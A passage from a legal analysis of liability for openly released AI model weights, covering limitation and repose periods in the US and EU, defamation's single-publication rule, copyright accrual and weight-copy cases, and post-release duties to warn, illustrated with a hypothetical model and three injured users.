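| Separate accrual | Harm from January 2032 to January 2034 |
| One continuing violation | All harm since January 2028 |

The first result is the likely one, because the developer did nothing each week. If he had used a hosted model, the developer's own machines would have produced every answer, and the argument for separate accrual would be much stronger. Under any of these rules, a jury could reduce his damages because he ignored his doctor.

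A second situation is when a law takes effect after the release. Courts generally presume that a new statute does not govern past conduct. If a state passed a law in 2029 requiring developers to test models before offering them to the public, it would not normally apply to M, which the developer had withdrawn in 2027. But a developer whose page was still open in 2029 would be offering its model after the law began, and could hardly claim that all the relevant conduct had happened earlier.

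Legislatures can prevent such disputes by naming the event that starts the time limit. In 2007 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ledbetter v. Goodyear* that later pay cheques reflecting a discriminatory pay decision were not new violations, and in 2009 Congress changed the law to make each one a new violation. A statute on AI models could likewise specify whether each download is a new violation.

Penalties depend heavily on what a court counts as one violation. Under a hypothetical fine of $1,000 for each unlawful supply of a dangerous model, M's developer would owe $1,000 if a court counted one violation in September 2027, $30,000 if it counted each day of that month, and $10 million if it counted each of 10,000 downloads. The Tenth Circuit faced the same question in *Wyo-Ben*, where the Secretary might have broken the law every day or once every fiscal year. It left the question open because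 the company's suit was in time either way.

A suit for an injunction is often timely without the continuing-violation doctrine. In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court considered a local government's suit against a family that kept hogs in breach of a zoning ordinance. It held that the suit was within the six-year limit because the harm occurred on every day the hogs were there, and that the lower court had been wrong to treat it as a "continuing wrongs" case. A regulator could similarly seek an order against a download page for as long as the page stayed open, no matter when the developer first put it up.

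### Statutes of repose in the United States

A limitation period bars a claim that someone could have brought. A statute of repose gives the defendant a right to be free of liability after a fixed time, even for injuries that have not yet happened. The discovery rule normally does not extend this period. Not every state has a repose statute for products, and those that do differ on what starts the period, which matters a great deal for free software.

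In Texas, a product liability claimant must sue within 15 years of the defendant's sale of the product, according to the state's courts in a Ford Explorer rollover case. The statute covers sales but not leases, and makes an exception for some diseases whose symptoms appear late, according to LegalFix's *Section 16.012. Products Liability*. M's developer never sold M, so a plaintiff could argue that the 15 years never started. On that reading, the deadline would eventually protect a company that charged for its model but not one that gave it away. A Texas court might avoid that odd result by reading "sale" broadly, but the exclusion of leases suggests that the legislature chose the word deliberately.

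Illinois's wording suits free releases better, because its period can start with a "delivery of possession". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the rule as an outer limit on claims in strict liability. The plaintiff must sue within 12 years of the first sale, lease or delivery by a seller, or within 10 years of the first delivery to a user, whichever ends sooner. The rule doesn't cover negligence claims. The legislature tried to include them in 1995, but the state's supreme court struck the amendment down in 1997. Illinois General Assembly's *735 ILCS 5/13-213* still contains the amended wording, which covers claims on "any theory or doctrine".

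People injured within the repose period get more time to sue. As Cavanagh explains in *Product Liability and Wrongful Death Cases*, they have two years from when they knew or should have known of the injury, but no more than eight years after it happened. For a child, the time to sue starts at 18.

Whether a continuing wrong can extend a repose period depends on the statute. In *Cunningham v. Huffman* (1993), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed it for medical malpractice where the negligent treatment had been continuous and unbroken. The court later explained that its ruling was based on the wording of the malpractice statute. The argument would probably fail for M, because its developer gave users no continuous treatment and the product statute starts the period at a delivery.

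### The European periods

The European Union's 2024 directive sets a limitation period and an expiry period, and a claimant must meet both. The limitation period is three years from the day the injured person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a business liable for the damage. This is more generous than California's rule to someone who cannot tell which model hurt her. National rules on suspending or interrupting the limitation period still apply.

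The right to compensation expires ten years after the defective product was placed on the market, unless the injured person has already started proceedings. This expiry period is 25 years if the victim could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to show itself. If someone took M's recommended dose in 2030 and first developed signs of organ damage in 2039, the expiry period would therefore end on 1 March 2052. She would still have to sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable business. Carla could not use the longer period if she fell ill at once, because her injury happened late but was not slow to show itself.

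A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, counted from when the modified product becomes available on the market. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. Where they do not, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a hazard, increase one or change its nature. Compressing M to fit on a laptop would usually not qualify. Retraining it as a medical adviser might, unless M's developer had expected people to do so.

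DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, notes that under the directive's preamble, a substantial change through a software update or an AI system's continued learning also counts as a new supply. Smaller updates do not restart the original period. The corrected version that M's developer published in October 2027 therefore does not give Carla a new period for the original file that hurt her.

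### The model or the copy

The ten years run from the date "the defective product which caused the damage" was placed on the market. The directive defines placing on the market as the first supply of a product on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. This happened once, on 1 March 2027, if the product is the model, but thousands of times if each downloaded copy is a product.

EU product safety law generally applies the phrase "placed on the market" to individual items. A toaster sold in 2030 gets its own date even if the manufacturer launched the design in 2025. On that approach, a copy downloaded from the developer's page on 20 September 2027 was placed on the market that day, and its ten-year period ends in September 2037. The developer would object that software has no individual items in this sense, because the developer makes nothing new for each customer and offers identical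 files to the public through one upload. It would add that its liability would never end while the page stayed open, but the same is true of a manufacturer that keeps selling a toaster.

The comparison with physical goods seems fairer for copies that the developer itself supplied, because it could have stopped supplying them. On this reading, the new directive would cover a copy of Llama 3.1 that Meta supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026.

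Treating copies made by strangers as separate products could harm the victim. A person who gives M to a friend for free is probably not acting commercially, so that copy may never have been placed on the market. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, and M's developer could argue this about a copy it never handled. The more sensible reading gives a stranger's copy the date of the download it came from. But that date may be impossible to find, and the directive does not state who must prove it.

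The same problem is more obvious in Illinois, because the statute counts from the delivery of the "product unit" that caused the injury, and a court could easily treat each download as a unit. For copies of copies, the ten-year limit refers to delivery to the first user and does not require that a seller made the delivery. If someone gets a copy from a friend in 2035, the limit might therefore not expire until 2045, although the developer would reply that it neither made nor delivered that unit.

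### Dates for Ana, Ben and Carla

The table assumes that M reached users in the EU and Illinois on 1 March 2027, that M as a whole is the product, and that each victim knew at once what had happened and who was responsible. Each date is the last day the victim could sue.

| | EU: three years from knowledge | EU: ten-year expiry | Illinois: strict liability | Illinois: negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
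| Ana | June 2031 | 1 March 2037 | June 2030 | June 2030 |
| Ben, against M's developer | May 2035 | 1 March 2037, or arguably January 2040 | May 2034 | May 2034 |
| Ben, against the firm that released the derivative | May 2035 | January 2040 if it substantially modified M | May 2034 | May 2034 |
| Carla | April 2040 | 1 March 2037, before her injury | Too late | April 2039 |

Ana has no difficulty suing in time unless she is slow to identify M. If she learned only in January 2035 which model had advised her, the three-year period would run until January 2038, but the EU expiry period would end her claim on 1 March 2037. In Illinois, the eight-year maximum would end her strict liability claim in June 2036 at the latest.

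Ben's second date against M's developer comes from the rule on substantial modification. The directive gives the modified product a new ten-year period but doesn't specify which businesses that period binds. Ben could argue that the new period binds everyone liable for the modified product, including the developer whose original fault survived in it. The developer would answer that it placed only M on the market, and that letting strangers renew its liability by modifying M would defeat the purpose of an expiry period. The developer's reading is more likely to prevail. Ben's three years end well before 2037, so the dispute doesn't affect him, but it would decide whether someone hurt by the same derivative in 2038 could still sue the developer.

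The directive may also help a claimant who sues the wrong company first. It preserves the right to compensation if the injured person has started proceedings against "an economic operator" that can be liable. On a literal reading, a timely suit against the derivative's maker might also preserve a claim against M's developer, but a court could instead require a timely suit against each defendant.

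Carla was injured in April 2037, about a month after the ten years ended. If each copy is a product, she has a claim only if the copy that hurt her left the developer's page, directly or through others, less than ten years before her injury. If it was downloaded just before the page closed, the latest possible time, she would have until about the end of September 2037 to sue under the directive. In Illinois, if the injury fell within the repose period, she would have the usual two years, until April 2039.

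Even if Carla is too late for strict liability, she can sue for negligence. The directive does not affect national fault claims, and German law allows up to 30 years from the harmful act for claims over bodily injury, though a shorter period applies once the victim knows the facts. In Illinois the repose statute does not cover negligence, so she has two years from her injury. In both places she would have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, using evidence that was by then ten years old.

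## Whether each copy is a new wrong

American defamation law generally treats a whole edition of a newspaper as one wrong, even though a false story can damage someone's reputation each time a new reader sees it. Copyright law treats each infringing copy or sale as a separate wrong. Either rule could apply to released model weights, because a model can produce false statements about real people and can reproduce text from its training data.

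### The single-publication rule

Defamation is a false statement that harms someone's reputation. The claim arises when the defendant "publishes" the statement, that is, communicates it to anyone other than the victim. Under the old English rule, every communication was a new wrong. In *Duke of Brunswick v Harmer* (1849), the Duke sent a servant to buy a 17-year-old newspaper issue. The time limit for suing was six years, but the court held that selling the old copy was a new publication, so the Duke could sue.

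With mass circulation, that rule meant publishers could face suits over old stock indefinitely, and suits in many states over one magazine story. American courts therefore adopted the single-publication rule, which treats one edition of a book or newspaper, or one broadcast, as one publication. Each person the publication defames has one claim, which covers the harm everywhere, and the time to sue starts when the edition first reaches the public. Later sales of the same edition do not restart it.

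New York's highest court applied the rule to websites in *Firth v. State of New York* (2002). The state had posted a report criticising George Firth, a former official, in December 1996. He sued in March 1998, after the one-year limit had passed, and argued that every visit to the page was a new publication. The court disagreed, partly because endless liability would discourage people from putting information online. It also held that adding an unrelated report to the site had not restarted the one-year period.

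The limitations period restarts when a publisher republishes a statement for a new audience, as when a paperback follows a hardback. In *Yeager v. Bowlin* (2012), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a website owner republishes a statement only by substantively changing or adding to it, or by directing it to a new audience.

English courts were still applying the 1849 rule in 2001, when the Court of Appeal held in *Loutchansky v Times Newspapers* that a newspaper published an archived online article again each time a reader opened it. Parliament ended this with section 8 of the Defamation Act 2013. If someone publishes a statement to the public and later publishes substantially the same statement, the one-year limit now runs from the first publication. This rule protects only the original publisher, and it does not apply if the later publication is made in a materially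 different manner. A court considers how prominent and extensive the later publication is, so moving an obscure web page to the home page might start a new one-year period.

### A false statement in M

Suppose that M's answers also state, falsely, that a surgeon lost her licence for drinking. She would first have difficulty identifying what the developer published and when, because the weights file contains no readable sentences. If the release is the publication, it happened once, on 1 March 2027, and leaving the page open does not extend her time to sue, as in *Firth*. If the publication is the answer on a user's screen, each answer may be a new publication, but the user's own computer produced it, so the developer may not have published anything.

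A hosted model is an easier case, because the developer's machines send the false sentence to each user. It is also less like an edition, since the model generates each answer anew. The English Act may not help the developer much here, because its protection begins with a publication "to the public", and an answer to one person in a private chat may not qualify.

A new version of M that still contained the falsehood would be a closer question. The developer would argue that it had not changed the statement, and the surgeon would compare the new version to a paperback. I expect her comparison to be the better one in an American court, because the developer made a new file, chose to issue it and could have tested it first. An English court might reach the opposite result, since the Act protects a publisher that repeats substantially the same statement in much the same way.

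A stranger who uploads M again is a separate publisher, and a claim against them has its own time limit. New York's highest court held in *Geraci v. Probst* (2010) that the maker of a statement is not liable when someone else repeats it without the maker's authority or participation. The surgeon could reply that an open licence authorises everyone to redistribute the file. But permission to share a model is quite different from approval of a falsehood that the developer did not know it contained.

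None of this should prevent Ana from suing over her overdose. California's version of the rule limits each person to one claim per publication, and Ana has only one. Because the statute also covers "any other tort founded upon" a single publication, a developer might argue that the limitations period for injuries runs from release too. In defamation, harm usually begins when the statement circulates, so starting the period at release does most victims little harm. For bodily injury, it would amount to a statute of repose, which is normally for a legislature to enact.

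### Separate accrual in copyright

An American copyright owner has three years to sue after a claim accrues. Paula Petrella owned the copyright in a 1963 screenplay, and she alleged that MGM's film *Raging Bull* (1980) infringed it. She sued in 2009, and her claims covered only infringement in the previous three years. In *Petrella v. MGM* (2014), the Supreme Court let her seek damages despite the delay. Each infringing act started its own three-year period, so MGM's new copies and sales gave her new claims even though the film was almost 30 years old.

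Ten years later, in *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), the court considered the claim of an owner who had not known of the infringement. Sherman Nealy was in prison while his former business partner licensed their music to others. He sued in 2018 over uses going back to 2008. The court assumed, without deciding, that his time to sue ran from when he discovered the infringement. It held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages however old the infringement is.

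If M's weights contained an unlawful copy of a novel, these rulings would expose its developer to liability for a long time. Every download in September 2027 would involve new copying and distribution, with its own deadline for suing. A novelist who first learned of the copying in 2035 could perhaps still sue over the 2027 downloads. But the developer's own acts would stop when it closed the download page. Under *Petrella*, new infringements are distinct from the lingering effects of old ones, and a stranger's later copy would be the stranger's infringement.

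The developer might still be liable for helping strangers to infringe. American law generally protects the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses, a rule the Supreme Court set in a 1984 case about video recorders. Anderson, in a note for a New York University law journal, argues that this protection may cover AI developers only if they have no continuing relationship with their users. This is perverse for open models, because a developer that publishes weights and has no further involvement may be better protected than one that keeps supplying improvements. Anderson would instead ask whether the developer had reasonable alternatives that would have reduced infringement.

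### Whether the weights are a copy

Separate accrual matters to M's developer only if supplying the weights infringes copyright. Two European courts considered the status of weights in November 2025, a week apart.

Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training, which had not taken place in the United Kingdom. The remaining claim in the High Court's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) was that the model's weights were an "infringing copy". British law forbids a business to import, distribute or possess such a copy if it knows or has reason to believe the copy is infringing.

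Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted Getty's argument that an infringing copy need not be a physical object, so a file could be one, but she held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work. She contrasted the weights with a memory chip in an earlier case that had held a copy of a computer game for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy for that time. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs. An early version was a 3.44-gigabyte file, while one dataset used in its training was about 220 terabytes. Getty objected that a company could evade British copyright by training abroad and importing the result. The judge answered that Parliament could not have meant the law to cover something that was not a copy.

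In case she was wrong on the law, she also found that downloading the weights in Britain would count as importing them, that there had probably been many downloads, "perhaps running into millions", and that Stability was responsible for distributing the weights through Hugging Face. Stability's hosted service could not infringe in this way, because its servers were abroad and no copy of the model reached the user. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability could therefore get round a ruling for Getty by offering the same model as a service.

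The judge in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) called the point one on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" and gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. Getty took the point to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce its members' lyrics. On 11 November 2025, the regional court ruled that both the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics delivered to users were reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). German law allows copying for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics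 memorised by ChatGPT*, the court applied this exception to preparing the training data but not to memorisation, which it regarded as a reproduction left in the finished model.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. MME (2026) reports that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the appeal as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court.

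These rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Getty did not allege that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its photographs, although the experts agreed that such models can memorise images. GEMA had evidence that ChatGPT could reproduce particular lyrics. An English judge could follow the High Court's reasoning and still hold that a model's weights infringed, if the judge found that they stored a recoverable copy of a photograph. Whether a model is an unlawful copy may therefore depend on the work, and a single file could infringe one songwriter's rights without infringing anyone else's.

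For a released model, the answer decides whether the wrong ends with training or lasts as long as people keep and share the file:

| Act after training | Weights contain an unlawful copy | Weights contain no copy |
|---|---|---|
| The developer supplies another download | A new infringement by the developer | No infringement by supplying the file |
| A stranger uploads the file again | A new infringement by the stranger | No infringement by sharing the file |
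| A British firm keeps the file for its business | An infringement if it knows or has reason to believe that the file is unlawful | No infringement by keeping the file |

The third row comes closest to a lasting wrong in copyright, because possession continues over time. The High Court noted in December 2025 that Stability had retired all the relevant models, but retiring a model does not remove its files from other people's computers. If a court ruled that those files were unlawful, the publicity could give the firms that have them reason to know it.

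### Filtering after training

Developers often respond to copyright complaints by filtering a model's outputs or by "unlearning", adjusting the weights to remove the influence of particular data. In *Position*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that neither can cure unlawful training. They assume for the sake of argument that the technique works perfectly, meaning the model answers every input exactly as if it had never trained on the work.

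Even then, they say, the developer has already copied the work, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still stolen them. They add that the weights can remain an infringing copy if anyone can recover the work from them using a machine. They cite *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), in which an American appeals court held that files of numerical instructions for building computer game levels were infringing.

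The point about past copying holds only if unauthorised training is unlawful, which American courts have not settled. By July 2025, two lower courts had treated training as fair use, the American defence for certain unlicensed uses (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In one of those cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which the paper relies on, the judge held that the training itself was fair but objected to Anthropic's library of pirated books. In 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against a legal research startup but stressed that the case did not concern generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

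The argument that the weights contain a copy of the work is strong against filters and much weaker against perfect unlearning. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so someone may still be able to extract the work. But if the weights themselves now respond to every input as though the work had never been in the training data, no prompt will extract it. Showing that they still hold a copy would then need evidence from the weight file itself.

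Treating training as a completed wrong also disadvantages copyright owners. The three-year limitations period would start at the copying, or at the latest when the owner discovered it, and once it expired the owner could no longer sue the developer over the training. To bring new claims based on new downloads, an owner would have to argue that the weights are themselves copies.

Filtering can still matter to the remedy. Wiggin (2025) reports that Getty dropped some of its claims partly because Stability had blocked the relevant prompts, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. The Munich court accepted that removing data from a trained model is difficult but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters and retraining as possible means. Those options suit a company that runs the model. A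 Stability witness told the High Court that the company's filters worked on its own server, and confirmed that her evidence did not apply to downloaded weights.

A developer that hosts its model has continuing exposure to liability because it delivers every output itself. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini model, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

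### Repetition after notice

An otherwise innocent repetition can become wrongful because of what the company knows. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, has proposed a "notice-and-blocking" rule for AI defamation. Under this rule, a company could be liable if it learns that its model is producing a specific false statement about someone, refuses to block it, and the model repeats it. In a 2023 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, he considers extending the idea to dangerous misinformation, such as an invented quotation from a reputable medical source. Readers are likely to trust such a quotation, and a company could easily block it once someone had pointed it out.

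Volokh acknowledges that the law on harmful falsehoods is unclear. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected claims against the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia that allegedly misidentified deadly species. The court relied partly on free-speech grounds but left room for claims of fraudulent or malicious misstatement. Under Volokh's proposal, notice would bring a company closer to that exception. Ana could use the proposal to argue that M's bad advice became more than an innocent error on 1 September 2027.

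The proposal works well for a hosted model. If the developer ignores the complaint, it knowingly repeats the falsehood in every later answer, which strengthens the case for treating each one as a new wrong. The proposal is also fair to the developer, which can avoid liability at modest cost. It works less well for a general tendency, such as giving unsafe doses for hundreds of drugs, because there is no single sentence to block.

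The developer cannot block the answer once people have downloaded the weights, so its inaction is not a refusal. Notice would still matter for copies it went on supplying, such as those people downloaded from M's page in September 2027. After 1 October, it would be better to notify the firm running M in its own product, since that firm can block the answer. Blocking by such a firm would not help someone running M alone at home, though a warning might.

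## The duty to warn after release

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from harm. M's developer could rely on that rule if it had tested M with reasonable care before releasing it in March 2027. It would argue that it had done nothing wrong, and that when it learned of the dangerous doses in September, it was a bystander and free to stay silent.

American courts use two rules to decide whether someone has a duty to warn after release. The continuing-risk rule covers anyone whose earlier conduct created a lasting danger, and the post-sale duty to warn covers commercial sellers and distributors of products. German courts go further and require manufacturers to keep looking for dangers after a sale.

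### Blameless conduct and later silence

The continuing-risk rule appeared as section 321 of the first Restatement of Torts in 1934. Under this rule, a person who acts with no reason to expect danger, but later realizes or should realize that the act has endangered others, must take reasonable care to stop the risk from causing harm.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adapts one of the original illustrations. On Friday afternoon Mel lends his neighbour a car that he reasonably believes is in good repair. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes felt sluggish, but Mel does not tell the neighbour. On Saturday the brakes fail and the neighbour is hurt. Mel was not at fault in lending the car, but he can be liable for not warning the neighbour afterwards.

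Under section 39 of the third Restatement, which the American Law Institute published in 2012, a person whose earlier conduct, "even though not tortious", creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm, as long as it is "of a type characteristic of the conduct". *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) explains that section 39 merges two rules from the second Restatement of 1965. One was an earlier version of this rule, and the other covered people whom the defendant has injured and left helpless.

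Schwartz and Appel, who practise at a large law firm, urge courts to reject some other parts of the same chapter because those parts would greatly expand liability. But they treat section 39 as familiar law. They quote a comment from the 2005 draft, under which the rule matters most after a "discrete, nontortious act" that creates a continuing risk and does harm later. Publishing the weights of a carefully tested model fits that description closely.

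The word "characteristic" keeps the rule from covering every chain of events. In another of the Restatement's illustrations, Bill takes his friend Mike to a basketball game, where Mike, distracted by his team's heavy defeat, falls down the stairs. The rule does not oblige Bill to help him, because taking a friend to a game carries no characteristic risk of such a fall.

M's developer would therefore describe its conduct broadly, as releasing a general-purpose tool. Ana would describe it as giving the public a machine that answers questions, with the characteristic risk that people act on wrong answers. Her description seems better because people use M in order to act on its answers. If she had tripped over the power cable of the computer running M, her injury would be more like Mike's.

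Even when the rule applies, it establishes only a duty of care. A driver whose car stalls on the road owes a duty to other motorists, but on some roads a reasonable driver would do nothing. M's developer would breach its duty only if it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and reasonable care could not include retrieving files from computers the company cannot reach.

#### A rule that courts rarely use

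Many jurisdictions have adopted the continuing-risk rule, but the supporting case law is thin. *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (2025), by Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal, examines how often courts apply the rule and counts 31 jurisdictions that have adopted it, down from 32 in the draft that Jotwell reviewed. It includes a jurisdiction if at least one court there has applied the rule and none has rejected it, so a single decision can be enough. Delaware's highest court declined in 2009 to adopt any section of the Restatement volume that contains section 39.

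According to Jotwell, only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite the rule frequently. Everywhere else, fewer than ten cases have relied on it. Cardi and his co-authors also found many cases in which the rule would clearly have created a duty, but the court debated the duty at length without mentioning it.

One explanation is that lawyers and judges do not know about the rule. If lawyers never argue it, courts never apply it, and the next lawyer finds no precedent to cite. Another explanation is that the rule seems to have no limit. Most negligence defendants did something that created a risk, so a literal reading would impose a duty to warn or rescue in most negligence cases. The published article proposes a limit that might make judges less reluctant to use the rule. Ana's case is stronger than most because M's developer created the danger, learned exactly what it was and had the means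 to tell people. But outside Texas and West Virginia, her lawyers might have to explain the rule to the judge.

### Warnings from sellers

The post-sale duty to warn has a longer record in court. The leading early case is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959). Buick, a division of General Motors, launched its 1953 cars in the autumn of 1952. Within weeks, dealers saw power brakes fail suddenly because a seal let the brake fluid escape. Buick told its dealers to replace the defective parts at General Motors' expense whenever a 1953 car came in, and it produced more than 44,000 repair kits in the first quarter of 1954. It did not tell the owners, and the assistant service manager of one dealership testified that "it was a hush thing."

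In January 1954 the brakes failed on Leon Friend's Buick, but he managed to get it to a dealership. The assistant service manager forgot about the brakes, drove the car across the workshop and crushed the leg of a mechanic, Robert Comstock. Surgeons had to amputate the leg.

The court held that General Motors might be liable even if it had designed and tested the brakes carefully. Once it discovered the fault, it had to use all reasonable means to warn the owners. General Motors replied that a warning would have changed nothing, because Friend already knew that his brakes had failed. The court rejected this argument because Friend looked after his car and, if warned earlier, would probably have had the brakes repaired before they failed.

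Buick's general service manager also testified that the company did not know who all the owners were and had done nothing to find out. M's developer would also say that it did not know everyone who had the weights, and a jury might want to hear what it had done to find out.

#### The cultivator

The difficulty of finding owners was central to *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (Iowa Supreme Court, 1999). In May 1993 a folding wing of a borrowed cultivator fell on Leo Lovick, an experienced farmer, as he prepared the machine for use. Wil-Rich had sold the cultivator in 1981, and the man who lent it to Lovick was at least its second owner.

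Wil-Rich had heard of a similar accident in 1983. It received eight more reports, and in 1988 it began putting a new warning label on the machines it was making. It did not try to contact owners of older machines until 1994, mainly because those owners were hard to identify and locate. Deere & Company, a competitor with a similar design, had started looking for its own customers in 1983.

Wil-Rich denied that it had any duty to warn after the sale, but an existing Iowa statute suggested otherwise. The statute gave manufacturers a defence if their product matched the state of the art when they made it, but stated that this did not reduce their duty to warn of dangers they learned about later.

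The jury awarded Lovick and his wife about $2 million. The Iowa Supreme Court accepted that the duty existed but ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had given the jury essentially the test for warnings at the time of sale. Warnings after a sale need a different test because the manufacturer no longer controls the product and may be unable to reach its users. The court told trial judges to use the test in section 10 of the Restatement on product liability.

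Under section 10, a commercial seller or distributor is liable for harm that results from its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would warn when four conditions hold:

1. The seller is aware, or ought to be, that its product seriously endangers people or property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
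3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and those people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The conditions on this duty reflect how much it worried manufacturers. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes the two professors who drafted the product liability Restatement. They called post-sale warnings a "monster duty" and "timeless", since a manufacturer may have to warn about anything it has ever sold.

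Many states now recognise the duty through court decisions or statutes, according to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016). Ohio's statute, considered in the Ohio Supreme Court's *Linert v. Foutz* (2016), concerns risks that come to light only after the sale. If a developer already knew of a fault at release, people harmed by it would more naturally sue over the failure to warn them then. In January 2026 the Michigan Court of Appeals revived a claim by a cyclist who crashed when the front forks of his e-bike buckled. The seller had received earlier complaints about damaged forks, and the court left open whether the seller had taken reasonable care to warn, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Hoeker v. Arba Int'l, LLC* (2026).

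M meets the first condition from 1 September 2027 at the latest, when its developer learned of the dangerous doses. It meets the fourth because a notice costs very little and an overdose can kill. The second and third conditions are harder to meet because the developer does not know who has copies of M.

Section 10 also requires a commercial distributor, so, like the rest of American product liability, it may not cover free releases. The continuing-risk rule in section 39 has no such requirement. A university that released a model for research and later found a lethal fault in it would probably be outside section 10 but could still owe a duty under section 39.

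### The German duty to monitor

German courts required action after a sale earlier than *Comstock*, in another case about brakes. In 1940 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, considered the case of a wholesaler that had assembled taxis from imported American parts. Schwenzer (1987), in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, explains that the wholesaler could not at first have detected the faulty brake design. Once customers' complaints made the fault apparent, the wholesaler had to do everything it reasonably could to avert the danger.

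The Federal Court of Justice, now Germany's highest civil court, added a duty to monitor products. In its 1981 rulings on fungicides to which a fungus had become resistant, it held that a company selling mass-produced goods must watch them for still unknown harmful properties and keep up with scientific and technical developments in its field. This duty is in addition to a German manufacturer's duties to design its product safely, make it properly and give adequate instructions.

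In December 1986 the same court extended the duty in the Honda case, which concerned a motorcycle fitted with another company's handlebar fairing. Schwenzer reports that the court required a manufacturer to monitor other companies' accessories as well as its own, if customers use them so commonly that an incompatibility would make its product unsafe. *Referendarexamensklausur* (Koerber and Effer-Uhe, 2006) illustrates the danger with a fictional problem for law students, in which a fairing makes one model of motorcycle unstable at high speed. A distribution company that is a foreign manufacturer's only representative in Germany also has a duty to monitor.

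The comparison with open-weight models is close. Many people who run M at home use a compressed version made by someone else and run it with a third-party program. If a popular compressed version gave worse dosing advice than the original, the Honda ruling suggests that M's developer should have been watching for that. The ruling would be hard to extend to an obscure derivative with a dozen users. Ben's claim on this point would therefore depend partly on how widely people used the derivative that hurt him.

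A 2008 ruling on nursing beds with design faults that could start fires or trap patients shows when a warning is enough. A care insurance fund that had supplied the beds to people living at home paid to have them made safe and sued the manufacturer for the cost. According to a summary by DGUV (2009), the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, the manufacturer had to counter the danger, but had done so by fully informing the funds of the risks and how to remove them. The funds had their own statutory duty to provide safe beds, and the court assumed that they would fulfil it. Recall law governs whether a manufacturer must ever repair or take back a product.

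On this reasoning, if a hospital used M to suggest doses, M's developer could protect the patients by warning the hospital. A court could expect the hospital to act on the warning because it owes its patients care, but could not expect the same of a hobbyist who put M into a free app and then lost interest in it.

### Who can receive a warning

The problem of unknown owners predates software. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* notes that a manufacturer may learn of a danger decades after a sale, may have lost track of a resold product, and may need to reach employees who use the product as well as its owner. New Jersey courts have decided such cases on their particular facts. M is an extreme case because anyone who has a copy can make more copies and still keep the original.

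But the people who hold M are not equally hard to find:

| Recipient | Can M's developer find them? | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous downloaders | Seldom by name, though a public notice will reach some | Replace the file, or stop using it for doses |
| Hosting sites | Yes | Attach the warning to M's page and to known copies |
| Firms that run M in a product | Often, from correspondence or the firms' own publicity | Block dosing answers, change models, tell their users |
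| Makers of derivatives | Sometimes, if they named M as the parent | Test their own version, then correct it or warn |

A court could read the second condition of section 10 strictly and excuse the developer from warning anyone it cannot name. That would be a poor reading for software, because the developer can easily identify the group at risk as everyone using M and can post a notice where many of them will see it. Being unable to reach every user also does not excuse the developer from warning the firms it knows about.

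The strict reading would also give developers a bad incentive to avoid recording who downloads their weights. A developer that required an email address for each download would clearly have to warn those users, while a rival that didn't ask for one would have a better defence. Courts could avoid rewarding the rival by treating the choice to keep no records as part of its conduct at release, since anyone who publishes a file that cannot be changed later should expect to need a way of contacting its users.

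Warnings must also reach people who do not yet have the model. M's developer learned of the danger in September 2027, before the derivative that injured Ben existed. The firm that made the derivative published it in January 2030, and might have found M on a copy site in 2029. Emails sent in 2027 would have missed that firm, but a notice on the pages where people find M would have reached it.

Deleting the download page on 1 October 2027 might have been a mistake if the developer left nothing in its place. Removing the file stopped the company from supplying more copies, but someone who found M elsewhere and looked for its original page would not learn why it was gone. It would have been better to remove only the file and put a warning at the top of the page.

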